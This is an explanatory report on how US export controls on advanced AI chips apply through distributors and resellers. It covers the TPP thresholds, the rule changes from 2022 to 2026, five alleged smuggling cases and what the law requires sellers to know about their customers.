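# Can AI Chip Export Controls Be Enforced Through Distributors and Resellers?

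## AI chip export controls and how the chips are sold

The United States restricts exports of the most powerful AI accelerators, the processors used to train and run AI models, mainly to keep them out of China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules. These rules are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), a larger body of law on commercial goods.

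Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the restricted chips. They usually pass through at least one other firm, and sometimes three or four, before reaching the organisation that uses them. These firms include server builders, wholesalers, local resellers and data-centre operators that rent out computing. Each firm knows its own customer, but few know who comes after that. The controls therefore depend heavily on firms that BIS does not run, many of them outside the United States, and it is unclear how much BIS can rely on them.

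### What BIS controls

BIS keeps a list of goods that may need an export licence, the Commerce Control List, and gives each entry an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. ECCN 3A090 covers the chips. ECCN 4A090 covers computers and computer parts that contain such a chip, so an accelerator is still controlled when it is built into a server. Several other entries have a paragraph ending in ".z" that applies these controls to such chips and computers when they are already on the list for another reason, such as encryption.

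Neither entry names a product. A chip falls under 3A090 if it is fast enough, and the main measure is "total processing performance", or TPP. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations (multiply two numbers, add a third), in trillions per second. The bit length is the size of those numbers in bits. The formula includes a factor of 2 because manufacturers' datasheets count one multiply-accumulate as two operations, so in practice TPP is the datasheet speed multiplied by the bit length. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, excluding a speed-up for sparse data, so its TPP is roughly 15,800 (990 × 16).

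The stricter half of the entry, 3A090.a, covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more; the H200's is about three times that threshold. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their "performance density", the TPP per square millimetre of chip, is 5.92 or more. Without that second test, a buyer could get round the first by wiring together many small, efficient chips. The other half, 3A090.b, covers some weaker chips, for instance those with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density between 1.6 and 5.92. BIS excludes chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as those in gaming cards, unless their TPP reaches 4,800. Even then, an exporter may be able to use an exception instead of applying for a licence.

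### Why the rules still apply abroad

BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* distinguishes exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. An export is a shipment out of the United States, and a re-export is a shipment from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country, even if the goods do not move. For example, a data centre in Malaysia makes an in-country transfer if it sells its servers to another company and leaves them in their racks.

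Suppose a server goes from California to a buyer in Singapore, who sells it to a firm in Malaysia, which sells it to a second Malaysian firm. These three steps are an export, a re-export and an in-country transfer, and US rules apply to each. If the Californian seller instead ships a server to Shanghai through Singapore, BIS treats the shipment as an export to China from the start.

The legal basis is simple for goods from the United States. BIS's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country) of U.S.-origin items* (2015) states that such an item stays under the EAR "regardless of how many times it is reexported, transferred, or sold". Nvidia's accelerators are a harder case, because the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them and a chip can go from Taiwan to a data centre in Asia without entering the United States. BIS claims jurisdiction over these chips through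 a foreign direct product rule. The rule covers an advanced chip made abroad if the chip is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if the factory that made it, or a major piece of equipment in that factory, is such a product. The most advanced chip factories all depend on American tools and design software, so the rule covers almost every chip that meets the 3A090 thresholds, whatever its destination.

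Whether the seller of a chip subject to the EAR needs a licence depends on where the chip is going, who will use it and for what. For accelerators, BIS requires licences for sales to three groups of countries. One of them, Country Group D:5, consists of countries under a US arms embargo and includes China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong. Sellers also need a licence to supply accelerators to any company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, even if the chips will be installed in Europe.

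BIS can claim jurisdiction over foreign resellers more easily than it can enforce its rules against them. Congress has authorised the agency to investigate abroad, check buyers before granting a licence and verify shipments afterwards, but the agency's officials are supposed to stay within the host country's laws as far as they can. BIS can impose civil penalties on a foreign reseller that breaks the rules or cut it off from American goods, but neither measure recovers the chips.

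### The controls since 2022

BIS introduced the chip controls on 7 October 2022 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which took effect in stages that month. The original 3A090 criteria also included how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for the Chinese market with slower links but much the same computing power. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the old criteria with simpler ones, and from November 2023 the A800 and H800 also needed licences. BIS has said both rounds aim to limit China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make its own advanced chips of military importance.

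The next large step was the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, days before leaving office. It would have extended licensing to the whole world in tiers and added controls on the weights of some AI models (the numbers a model learns in training). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters were unsure for the next year and a half which parts still applied. BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026. The same document added licence requirements for data centres that rent a lot of computing to Chinese companies and for five countries with a high risk of diversion, which is the passing of a controlled item to a user, place or purpose that the rules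 do not allow. BIS kept the worldwide reach over foreign-made chips.

Meanwhile, the limits on sales to China itself tightened and then loosened. In spring 2025 the administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip. According to the Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, Nvidia had designed the H20 to fit the Biden-era limits. That summer the administration let sales resume in return for a share of the revenue. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a far stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers.

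BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026. BIS had previously reviewed applications under a presumption of denial, meaning it would normally refuse them. It now reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, including the H200 and AMD's MI325X. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker ships to American customers, and the buyer must meet conditions on its security and its own customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment before export, so chips made in TSMC's factories in Taiwan pass through the United States on their way to China.

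BIS's new policy applies only to exports from the United States. Re-exports and in-country transfers to Chinese users remain under the presumption of denial, as do sales to the foreign branches of Chinese companies. A reseller in Singapore with a stock of H200s therefore has almost no chance of a licence to send them to Shenzhen, even though Nvidia might get one for the same chip and the same customer. The TPP limit of 21,000 also excludes Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, since the B200 has a TPP of about 36,000. The Financial Times found in mid-2025 that Chinese black-market buyers wanted the B200 most, so licensed H200s were unlikely to satisfy all of that demand.

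Licensed sales to China started slowly. In late February 2026, David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told a House committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By July more Chinese companies had licenses to buy the chips, but *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) still described deliveries as negligible. The first chips reached the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company was thought to have a US allowance of up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

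Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed products from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the three months to 25 October 2026. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping them and gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, that several big internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, and that around 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wants to reduce its dependence on American technology, had withheld approval for large imports. Most of that stock must have come from sales in other quarters or not yet have counted as sold, because $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips is only $4,000 each, a small fraction of the price of an H200. By late 2026 the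 Chinese government was as much of an obstacle to the legal trade as the American one.

### From designer to user

Nvidia designs its accelerators but owns no chip factories, so TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures them. The finished chip then goes onto a board in one of two common forms. One is a card that fits into a slot in an ordinary server and that a dealer can stock and sell individually. The other is a module installed in a group, often of eight, on a large board that needs a server built around it.

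Companies such as Super Micro and Dell build the boards into servers. They may sell a server directly to the company that will run it or to a distributor, a wholesaler with warehouses in many countries. The distributor sells to resellers, often small firms with local customers, and the resellers find the end users. An end user may be a data-centre company whose customers rent the chips over the internet.

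AI chips reach buyers by four main routes. The smallest unit of sale is the individual card, sold through resellers. Nvidia supplies distributors and board partners such as PNY, and they supply resellers, which sell to universities, laboratories and ordinary companies that want a few accelerators each. Resellers also sell whole servers. The server's builder, such as Super Micro or Dell, may know only the distributor or reseller that placed the order, and has to rely on that firm to identify the user.

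Large customers mostly buy servers directly from the companies that build them, not through wholesalers. Cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Meta order servers by the thousand, many of them from Taiwanese manufacturers like Foxconn and Quanta. Smaller firms that rent out accelerators often buy directly from Dell or Super Micro. The remaining route is to buy servers from the chip designer. Nvidia has its own line, DGX, though it sells many of those through partners too.

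Nvidia does not publish its revenue by route, and its accounts are little help in estimating it, because a server that Foxconn builds for a cloud company can appear in them as a sale to Foxconn. The best available figure comes from Kress, then the company's finance chief, who told investors in February 2025 that large cloud companies accounted for about half of data-centre revenue. Nearly all of those sales are direct, as are some of the rest, because AI laboratories, governments and the bigger rental firms also buy in bulk. The two reseller routes together must therefore account for less than half of data-centre revenue, and probably a good deal less.

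Most chips go directly to a fairly small number of large, well-known buyers, but most of the smuggling cases that American prosecutors have brought began with a reseller or with a server builder's sales to an intermediary. This is consistent with the idea that the danger lies in smaller sales through longer chains of intermediaries. The cases are weak evidence of how much smuggling starts there, though, because they also reflect where prosecutors looked. Even a small share of such a large trade can be a lot of chips.

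### Two meanings of enforcement through distributors

Enforcing the controls "through distributors and resellers" can mean either of two policies, and evidence for one often doesn't support the other.

One policy is to require intermediaries to check their customers. BIS cannot interview every buyer of a server in Kuala Lumpur, but the law can make the seller find out who the customer is, who owns it and what it wants the server for. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) takes this approach, requiring chip exporters, foreign foundries and data centres to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for indirect Chinese ownership. How much a seller must know before it becomes liable is a separate legal question. The policy depends on sellers being honest, reasonably competent and willing to refuse a profitable order when the customer's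 answers look wrong.

The other policy is to police the intermediaries themselves, on the assumption that some of them knowingly take part in evasion. In the November 2026 rule, BIS also warns that foreign firms that do so may face a temporary export ban or be put on the Entity List, its list of parties to whom controlled exports need a licence. A dishonest reseller will give acceptable answers to any customer questionnaire, so more paperwork won't stop it. BIS needs outside evidence from customs records, inspections, informants or the chips themselves, and much of it is in countries where American officials need the local government's consent to work.

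## How chips are diverted: front companies, false labels and third countries

Whether a chip has been diverted depends on who ends up with it, where, and whether that user needed a licence. Several legal practices move chips along much the same routes as smuggling, so the route alone is weak evidence of diversion.

In 2024 a reseller in Singapore could buy ten servers and sell them to a Malaysian university without a licence, but selling them to the Malaysian branch of a Beijing company would have been diversion.

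Transshipment means sending goods to their destination through another country. Shipping a server to Australia through Singapore is ordinary trade if the papers name the Australian user and that user is allowed to have it. The stop becomes part of a diversion when someone uses it to hide where the goods go next.

Rumours of the 2022 controls gave Chinese companies a chance to stockpile chips before the controls took effect. An A100, one of the chips covered by the first controls, may therefore be in a Beijing data centre today without having been smuggled, if it arrived before then.

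American law also punishes attempts and conspiracies, so some prosecutions concern chips that never left the country. Five cases against resellers, brokers and their partners show how the chips moved, or how the defendants allegedly planned to move them. The details below are allegations by prosecutors and agents, except where a defendant has pleaded guilty.

### American companies that fronted for Chinese buyers

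Prosecutors say that Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li used their company, Janford Realtor LLC of Tampa, Florida, to buy Nvidia chips for customers in China. Despite its name, the company never took part in a property deal. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), the group sent 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two further exports, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s. Fortune (2025) reported that the group found its Chinese customers before placing orders through Janford and another American company.

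Janford's chips came from an electronics company in Huntsville, Alabama, owned by Brian Raymond. OODA Loop, a security and technology news site, identified the company as Bitworks, a seller of Nvidia and AMD hardware, and reported that it had acquired the chips legally. Prosecutors have charged Raymond as a member of the conspiracy, which is unusual among the five cases. If they are right, the reseller that should have questioned Janford already knew about the scheme. Raymond, Ho, Li and a fourth defendant, Jing Chen, were under indictment by November 2025.

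Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang set up ALX Solutions in El Monte, California, soon after BIS began to require licences for the chips. In *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint Alleging They Illegally Shipped*, the Justice Department alleged that they exported goods worth tens of millions of dollars to China. Investigators found at least 20 shipments from ALX to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese Nationals Used US Firm to Illegally Export Chip Tech to China* (2025).

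The Sun, a Malaysian newspaper, reported that ALX bought more than 200 H100s from Super Micro between August 2023 and July 2024 and declared that its customers were in Singapore and Japan. A 2023 invoice for about $28.5 million listed a customer in Singapore. American export control officers stationed there could not confirm that the shipment had arrived, and no such company existed at the address on the invoice. Prosecutors charged Geng and Yang in August 2025.

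In a Houston case, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, which announced the wider investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, says they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for the chips. CyberScoop, a security news site, described the whole $160 million as sales to Chinese businesses, but the Justice Department's figure includes attempted exports.

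The Wire China, a news magazine, traced one of the orders through court documents. On 15 January 2025, a company called Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later, Hsu paid Lenovo, the computer maker, the same amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 boards carrying 2,400 H100s and H200s. Lenovo and Hsu agreed to split the order into three transactions.

Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, called Hao Global a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources" (Dennis, 2026, *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*). Anyone who checked its accounts should have asked who was really paying for $55.6 million of hardware.

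### The warehouse in New Jersey

After buying the chips, smugglers still have to get them out of the country. Two BIS special agents described this stage of the Houston case in sworn statements.

*Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025) alleges that Fanyue Gong, the owner of a technology company in Brooklyn, hired workers to relabel Nvidia hardware. On 10 May 2025, a representative of an American logistics company told agents about pallets of the hardware bound for a warehouse in New York, some of which were already at the logistics company's New Jersey warehouse. Two days later, an undercover agent went to the New Jersey warehouse and watched workers cover the Nvidia labels with those of "Sandkyan", a brand that does not seem to exist.

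The New York shipping company that normally received the pallets had been filing export declarations for "adapters" since March. The declarations listed an air freight facility near Toronto as the destination, a Colorado company as the exporter, and the goods as needing no licence. The Colorado company's address was a co-working space where nobody had heard of it. O'Neill believes that at least one earlier shipment of "adapters" contained Nvidia chips and went to Hong Kong.

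Agents took away more than $30 million worth of hardware. With it they found an invoice to an Australian company for 100 H200s, which listed Australia as the final destination, and shipping papers from a Massachusetts retailer. The goods therefore probably came from more than one seller. Each seller's paperwork may have looked normal, but the logistics company could see that all the pallets were going to the same place.

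The people waiting for the hardware did not realise that the government had it. According to *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), they thought the undercover agent had stolen it, and they paid $1 million, about 3 per cent of its value, to get it back. Before paying, they sent six people to check the boxes. Fox alleges that Benlin Yuan, the head of a Virginia IT company with a Beijing parent, organised the inspection and agreed to tell the inspectors not to mention China. Yuan later allegedly helped plan a false story for BIS about who the customer was.

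Prosecutors charged Gong with conspiring to smuggle goods and Yuan with conspiring to violate export control law. President Trump's decision to allow some chip sales to China then complicated the Houston prosecution. In early June 2026, Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered the Justice Department to give the defence unpublished White House material on that policy. The department claimed privilege, and Hoyt had already indicated that a refusal would justify dismissing the case, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). On 15 June, Hoyt withdrew the order and postponed the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026).

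That dispute was about what prosecutors had to disclose, and Hoyt's reversal excluded no evidence. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) mentions "one decision excluding key evidence" in the chip cases but doesn't name the court or give the reason. This may be a separate ruling, or EconoTimes may have misdescribed the Houston one.

### Customers in Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore

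Tommy Shad English, Matthew Kelly and Stanley Yi Zheng allegedly tried to get a server builder to export AI chips for them. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle Artificial*, English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a Californian company in October 2023, in the name of a Thai firm. Six hundred of the servers contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. English signed a certificate that the servers were not going to China, and paid more than $20 million towards the order in January 2024.

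That month English also asked the seller to copy Kelly and Zheng into an email exchange about its compliance review. The seller replied that Zheng's company was in China and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai firm was on the list. In early February the chipmaker tried to verify the end user in Thailand and could not, and the sale fell through. In April English went back to the same seller with an order for 500 servers in the name of a second Thai firm and signed another certificate, but that sale also failed.

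Nvidia and Supermicro tipped off the authorities about the scheme, according to The Daily Signal's account of the criminal complaint, so they are very likely the unnamed chipmaker and seller. Nvidia said in CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* that its "due diligence process works well". It worked in this case, though English had made due diligence easier by introducing the seller to Zheng. Prosecutors filed charges in March 2026, two years after the first order collapsed. They rely partly on text messages in which Zheng told Kelly to leave China out of a sales pitch because mentioning it would attract the government's attention.

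The newest of the five cases is also the largest. On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, a reseller near Los Angeles. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) announced three counts against him. Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026) reported that Lui and others allegedly bought servers through Earthmade in 2023 and 2024 and sent them to China through Malaysia and Singapore, using false documents that named permitted end users. One order was for 27 servers at about $7.6 million, or $280,000 each. At that price, $300 million would buy more than a thousand servers.

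Earthmade received over $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. Shipping companies do not normally pay for the cargo they carry. Earthmade's bank could have seen the source of the payments, but the firms that supplied the servers would not have, because the money went to Earthmade.

| Case | Seller | Who posed as the buyer | Third countries named or used | What raised the alarm | Last known legal step |
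|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | Super Micro | ALX, with supposed customers abroad | Singapore, Japan, Malaysia | US officers could not find the Singapore customer | Geng and Yang charged, August 2025 |
| Hao Global and Operation Gatekeeper | Lenovo and others | Hao Global and other straw buyers | Thailand, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia, Canada | A logistics company's representative told agents about the pallets | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty, October 2025; Gong and Yuan charged late 2025; Houston trial delayed, June 2026 |
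| Janford Realtor | Raymond's company in Alabama | Janford | Malaysia, Thailand | Unclear | Four people indicted, November 2025 |
| English, Kelly and Zheng | Apparently Super Micro | Two Thai firms | Thailand | The seller saw a link to China; the chipmaker could not verify the end user | Three people charged, March 2026 |
| Earthmade Computer | Earthmade, which had bought the servers | End users named in false documents | Malaysia, Singapore | Unclear | Lui indicted and arrested, autumn 2026 |

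### Where the lawful sale ended

In four of the five cases, the hardware went to an American company before it went abroad. A sale between American firms needs no export licence, though a seller who knows that the buyer plans an illegal export can still be liable. Super Micro dealt with a company in El Monte, and Lenovo with one in the Houston area. The illegal conduct began when those companies, or someone working with them, prepared the goods for export. In the Tampa case, it allegedly began one step earlier, when Raymond sold to Janford.

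In these cases the foreign customer was mostly a name on a form, and the plan to send the chips to China allegedly existed before they left the United States. This differs from the common picture, in which chips are exported honestly and a foreign reseller later diverts them.

In the order by English, Kelly and Zheng, by contrast, the server builder would have been exporting directly to Thailand, so both it and the chipmaker looked for the customer there. Super Micro was selling to ALX over much the same months. If Super Micro was also the server builder in the first case, it stopped a $170 million order from a supposed Thai buyer while selling H100s to a small Californian company that was allegedly sending them to China. Sellers may look harder at very large orders, or at orders they have to export themselves, but two cases are not enough to tell which.

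BIS's November 2026 rule requires licences for five high-risk countries (Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil), with an exception for buyers headquartered in the United States, EconoTimes reported. The first three appear repeatedly in the prosecutions. When the Earthmade servers left for Malaysia and Singapore, neither destination needed a licence, so false papers only had to name an acceptable user. Under the new rule, an exporter in Earthmade's position would have to apply to BIS or lie about the goods themselves.

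A licence requirement for Malaysia probably makes the simplest diversion schemes harder and pushes other smugglers towards false descriptions or other countries. Smugglers in the Houston case were allegedly already using such methods. The requirement would not stop a box of chips labelled "adapters" and addressed to Toronto. It also doesn't cover Japan, Taiwan or Australia, each of which was a supposed destination in at least one case.

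### Who noticed

The sellers clearly raised the alarm in only one of the five cases, that of English, Kelly and Zheng. In two others, the decisive information came from American officers in Singapore who went looking for ALX's customer and from the logistics company in the Houston case. It is unclear what first drew investigators to Janford or Earthmade, so detection may have come from outside the seller's own checks in as many as four cases.

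In four of the five cases, agents or prosecutors say at least some hardware reached China. In the other, the sellers' checks worked and the chips were never delivered.

Court cases are a poor measure of how well sellers' checks work. When a salesman refuses a suspicious order, usually nobody is prosecuted, because there is little to investigate and the customer can go elsewhere. Sellers may turn away many such buyers for each one who ends up in court. The cases do show that signed statements are weak evidence. English signed one for each of his two orders, and the first was stopped by an email that revealed the Chinese connection and by an attempt to find the customer in Thailand.

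The outside sources had access that the sellers lacked. The officers in Singapore could visit an address, and the logistics company handled the boxes after the sale. Much of the other evidence consists of bank transfers and export declarations, which the government can obtain but a server builder normally can't. Better questions at the point of sale might have exposed Hao Global, which lacked assets, but they would have been less effective against a reseller with a real business and a ready explanation.

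### Why the published totals differ

Dennis counted four cases involving eleven people and roughly $974 million. The total is made up of $510 million of servers that allegedly reached China in a separate case against three people linked to Super Micro, $300 million for Earthmade, $160 million for Houston and $3.89 million for Tampa. Dennis notes that these figures do not all measure the same thing. The Houston figure includes attempted exports. The Tampa figure is the money the group received by wire from China, and the hardware in that case, including the ten supercomputers, was probably worth much more.

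EconoTimes counted five cases and 14 defendants but did not name the fifth case. The three extra defendants are probably English, Kelly and Zheng. They could also be Geng and Yang of ALX plus Hao Global, if the company is counted as a defendant alongside its owner.

A total of six cases worth about $3 billion is also cited. The five reseller cases and the Super Micro case add up to a little over $3 billion only if the total includes English's undelivered $170 million order and all $2.5 billion worth of servers at issue in the Super Micro case. Freifeld (2026), in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, gave that $2.5 billion figure for the whole alleged conspiracy, and it is nearly $2 billion more than Dennis counted as having gone on to China. Nearly all of the gap between $974 million and $3 billion therefore comes from how one case is measured. Neither figure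 is an estimate of the total amount smuggled.

### What American prosecutors do not see

All these cases have a link to the United States. Nearly all the defendants lived there, and the others could be arrested if they visited, as Zheng, who is from Hong Kong, was in March 2026. Most of the schemes began with an American buyer, but that may partly reflect whom American agents can reach. A reseller in Hanoi that buys a server from a wholesaler in Singapore and sends it to Shenzhen may break US law without involving an American witness, bank account or warehouse.

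Trade records show some of the diversion that the court cases miss. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that studies illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Neither Vietnam nor India appears in the five prosecutions. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $270,000 each, or roughly the price of one of Earthmade's servers. Federal prosecutors would seldom pursue trade this small.

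Other governments have begun to bring cases too. Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026 over AI servers sent to China, according to AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026).

Epoch AI, a research institute, tries to correct for these gaps. It starts with a database of alleged diversions, then adjusts for allegations that are false or exaggerated and for cases that investigators and journalists never found. It leaves out attempts known to have failed, so the English order would not count.

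Cases also reach court years after the alleged exports. Earthmade's alleged exports took place in 2023 and 2024, and the indictment came in September 2026. Most of the hardware in the five cases is from Nvidia's A100, H100 and H200 lines, which are older than Blackwell. At that pace, many current schemes to divert Blackwell chips will not reach an American court until 2028 or later.

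## What sellers must know about their customers

In most of the reseller cases, a server builder or computer maker sold hardware to a customer that allegedly lied about where the hardware would go. Whether such a seller also breaks the law depends largely on what it knew, and American export law defines "knowledge" more broadly than its everyday meaning.

### What counts as knowledge

Under the EAR, people know a fact if they are sure of it or substantially certain that it will come about. They also count as knowing it if they have "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". BIS can infer that awareness from evidence that they consciously disregarded facts they knew or deliberately avoided learning more.

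A salesman who strongly suspects that a server is going to Shenzhen and decides not to ask legally knows where it is going. A salesman who never suspected anything probably lacks that knowledge, even if a more careful colleague would have been suspicious. In 2004 BIS proposed also counting what a reasonable person would have recognised, but it never adopted the change.

In its know-your-customer (KYC) guidance, Supplement No. 3 to Part 732 of the EAR, BIS explains how to apply the definition. A seller first looks for red flags, which are abnormal features of an order that suggest an improper user, use or destination. If there are none, the seller may rely on what the customer says and has no general duty to investigate. If there is one, the seller has to ask questions and reconsider the order. If the answers explain the red flag, the sale can go ahead. Otherwise the seller should drop the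 order, or submit the facts to BIS and wait for its response. If the seller ships anyway, BIS may treat the unexplained red flag as evidence of knowledge.

Most of the supplement's examples are older than the AI chip trade. They include customers who have little business background, won't discuss the end use, decline routine installation, offer cash for a very expensive item, or name a freight forwarder (a company that arranges shipping) as the final destination. Another is a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. Janford Realtor, the Tampa property company that allegedly bought AI chips for China, was a similarly unlikely customer.

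Sellers have a reason to stay ignorant because ignorance is a defence to some charges. The guidance therefore warns them not to "self-blind", for instance by telling sales staff to discourage customers from saying where the goods are going. Such a policy is no defence, and BIS usually treats it as an aggravating factor.

A company may also have to answer for what its employees know, even if they hid it from colleagues. Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty over sales to a Chinese military university on the Entity List. According to the Justice Department, employees in China knew that the customer's name was an alias for the university and hid this from the company's export compliance team. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, which describes the case without naming Cadence, puts BIS's civil penalty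 at $95 million and the forfeitures at $45 million.

### When a seller is liable

Accounts of the law differ on whether BIS has to prove knowledge before it can fine a seller. The answer depends on the violation. Section 764.2 of the EAR lists the violations separately, and only some of its paragraphs mention a state of mind. These are the ones that matter most to chip sellers:

| Paragraph | What it forbids | State of mind in the text |
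|---|---|---|
| (a) | Doing what the EAR prohibit, such as exporting without a required licence | None |
| (b) | Causing, aiding, inducing or permitting a violation | None |
| (c) | Soliciting or attempting a violation | None stated, though an attempt implies an aim |
| (d) | Conspiring to bring about a violation | None stated, though a conspiracy implies an agreement |
| (e) | Selling, buying, storing, moving, financing or servicing an item connected with a violation | Knowledge that a violation has occurred, is about to occur or is intended |
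| (g) | Making false or misleading statements, or hiding material facts, in export documents or to BIS | None |
| (h) | Acting to evade the rules | Intent to evade |

Courts have accepted that BIS can impose some civil penalties without proving knowledge, as in *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), which a federal appeals court decided under an earlier export statute. In 2023 the hard drive maker Seagate agreed to pay BIS $300 million for supplying the Chinese technology company Huawei without licences, though it said it had believed the sales were legal.

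However, some licence requirements apply only if the seller has knowledge, so breaking them requires knowledge even under paragraph (a). For example, according to Morrison Foerster, BIS's November 2026 control on data centres that serve Chinese companies applies when the exporter has "knowledge" at the time of the transaction that the chips will go to such a data centre.

For an ordinary server, a seller's liability depends largely on who exports it. A company that ships one from California to Beijing without a licence violates paragraph (a), whatever it believed about the rules. So does a reseller in Kuala Lumpur that sends one on to Beijing. A server builder that sells to a company in Los Angeles exports nothing. If the customer then smuggles the server, BIS would normally have to rely on paragraph (e) and prove that the builder knew. Paragraph (b) doesn't mention knowledge, but it would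 be hard to argue that a deceived seller "permitted" the export.

BIS treats a shipment that merely passes through a country as an export to its real destination. On a strict reading, an exporter that ships to Malaysia in good faith has therefore made an unlicensed export to China if its customer always meant to send the goods there. The exporter's actual risk is smaller than that reading suggests, because BIS's penalty guidelines consider how much the company knew and how good its compliance programme is.

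Criminal liability is narrower because it applies only to those who "willfully" violate the export rules. Courts generally take this to mean that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, though not necessarily which rule it broke. An individual can go to prison for up to 20 years, and the fine can reach $1 million per violation. The maximum civil penalty is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is more. For a $55.6 million order like the one Hao Global placed with Lenovo, that would be about $111 million, so a large seller has reason to be careful even if it never intends to break the law.

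### What sellers check

BIS doesn't prescribe standard checks for an ordinary sale, but large sellers mostly run similar ones. The cheapest is list screening, in which software compares the names and addresses in an order with the Entity List and other government lists, and staff review the near matches. This catches parties the government already knows about, but a company registered last month to buy chips won't be on any list.

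Sellers also check who the customer is and who owns it. They use company registers, financial accounts and websites, and sometimes visit the customer. Ownership matters for AI chips because a company in Singapore with a Chinese parent needs a licence that a Singapore company without one may not need. Registers in some countries name only the immediate shareholder, which may be another company or a person holding the shares for someone else.

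An end-user certificate is a signed statement of who will use the goods, where and for what. Tommy Shad English allegedly signed two false ones while trying to order servers for Thai firms. A certificate proves little about the buyer, but it makes lying riskier because a false one can support a separate charge.

The last check is a review for red flags, such as an order too big for the customer, payment from an unfamiliar third party, or delivery to a warehouse. This review takes judgement, and the reviewer often works for the same company as the salesperson who wants the order.

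A distributor that buys servers for stock may not yet know who will use them, so it can't reliably certify the end user to its supplier. The supplier has to rely on a contract that requires the distributor to check its own customers later, and this only works if the supplier is willing to enforce the contract against a valuable customer. Morrison Foerster recommends that companies supplying or running data-centre equipment include audit rights, grounds for suspending supply and a duty to cooperate with end-use checks in their contracts.

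### BIS's guidance for the chip trade

In May 2025, when BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI diffusion rule, it also published guidance on the diversion of advanced chips. The guidance adds red flags specific to the chip trade, including customers that began buying advanced chips only after the October 2022 controls. It also suggests that sellers check a new customer's date of incorporation and parent company, and whether the data centre has enough power, cooling and floor space for the equipment.

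The power test is useful because a buyer's electricity supply is hard to fake. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts. If the 600 controlled servers in English's first order were that size, as their price suggests, they would have needed around 6 megawatts, excluding cooling. A real operator could show a contract for that much electricity, while a shell company would have to forge one or find a data centre willing to vouch for it. The test is less useful for small orders, which fit into almost any server room.

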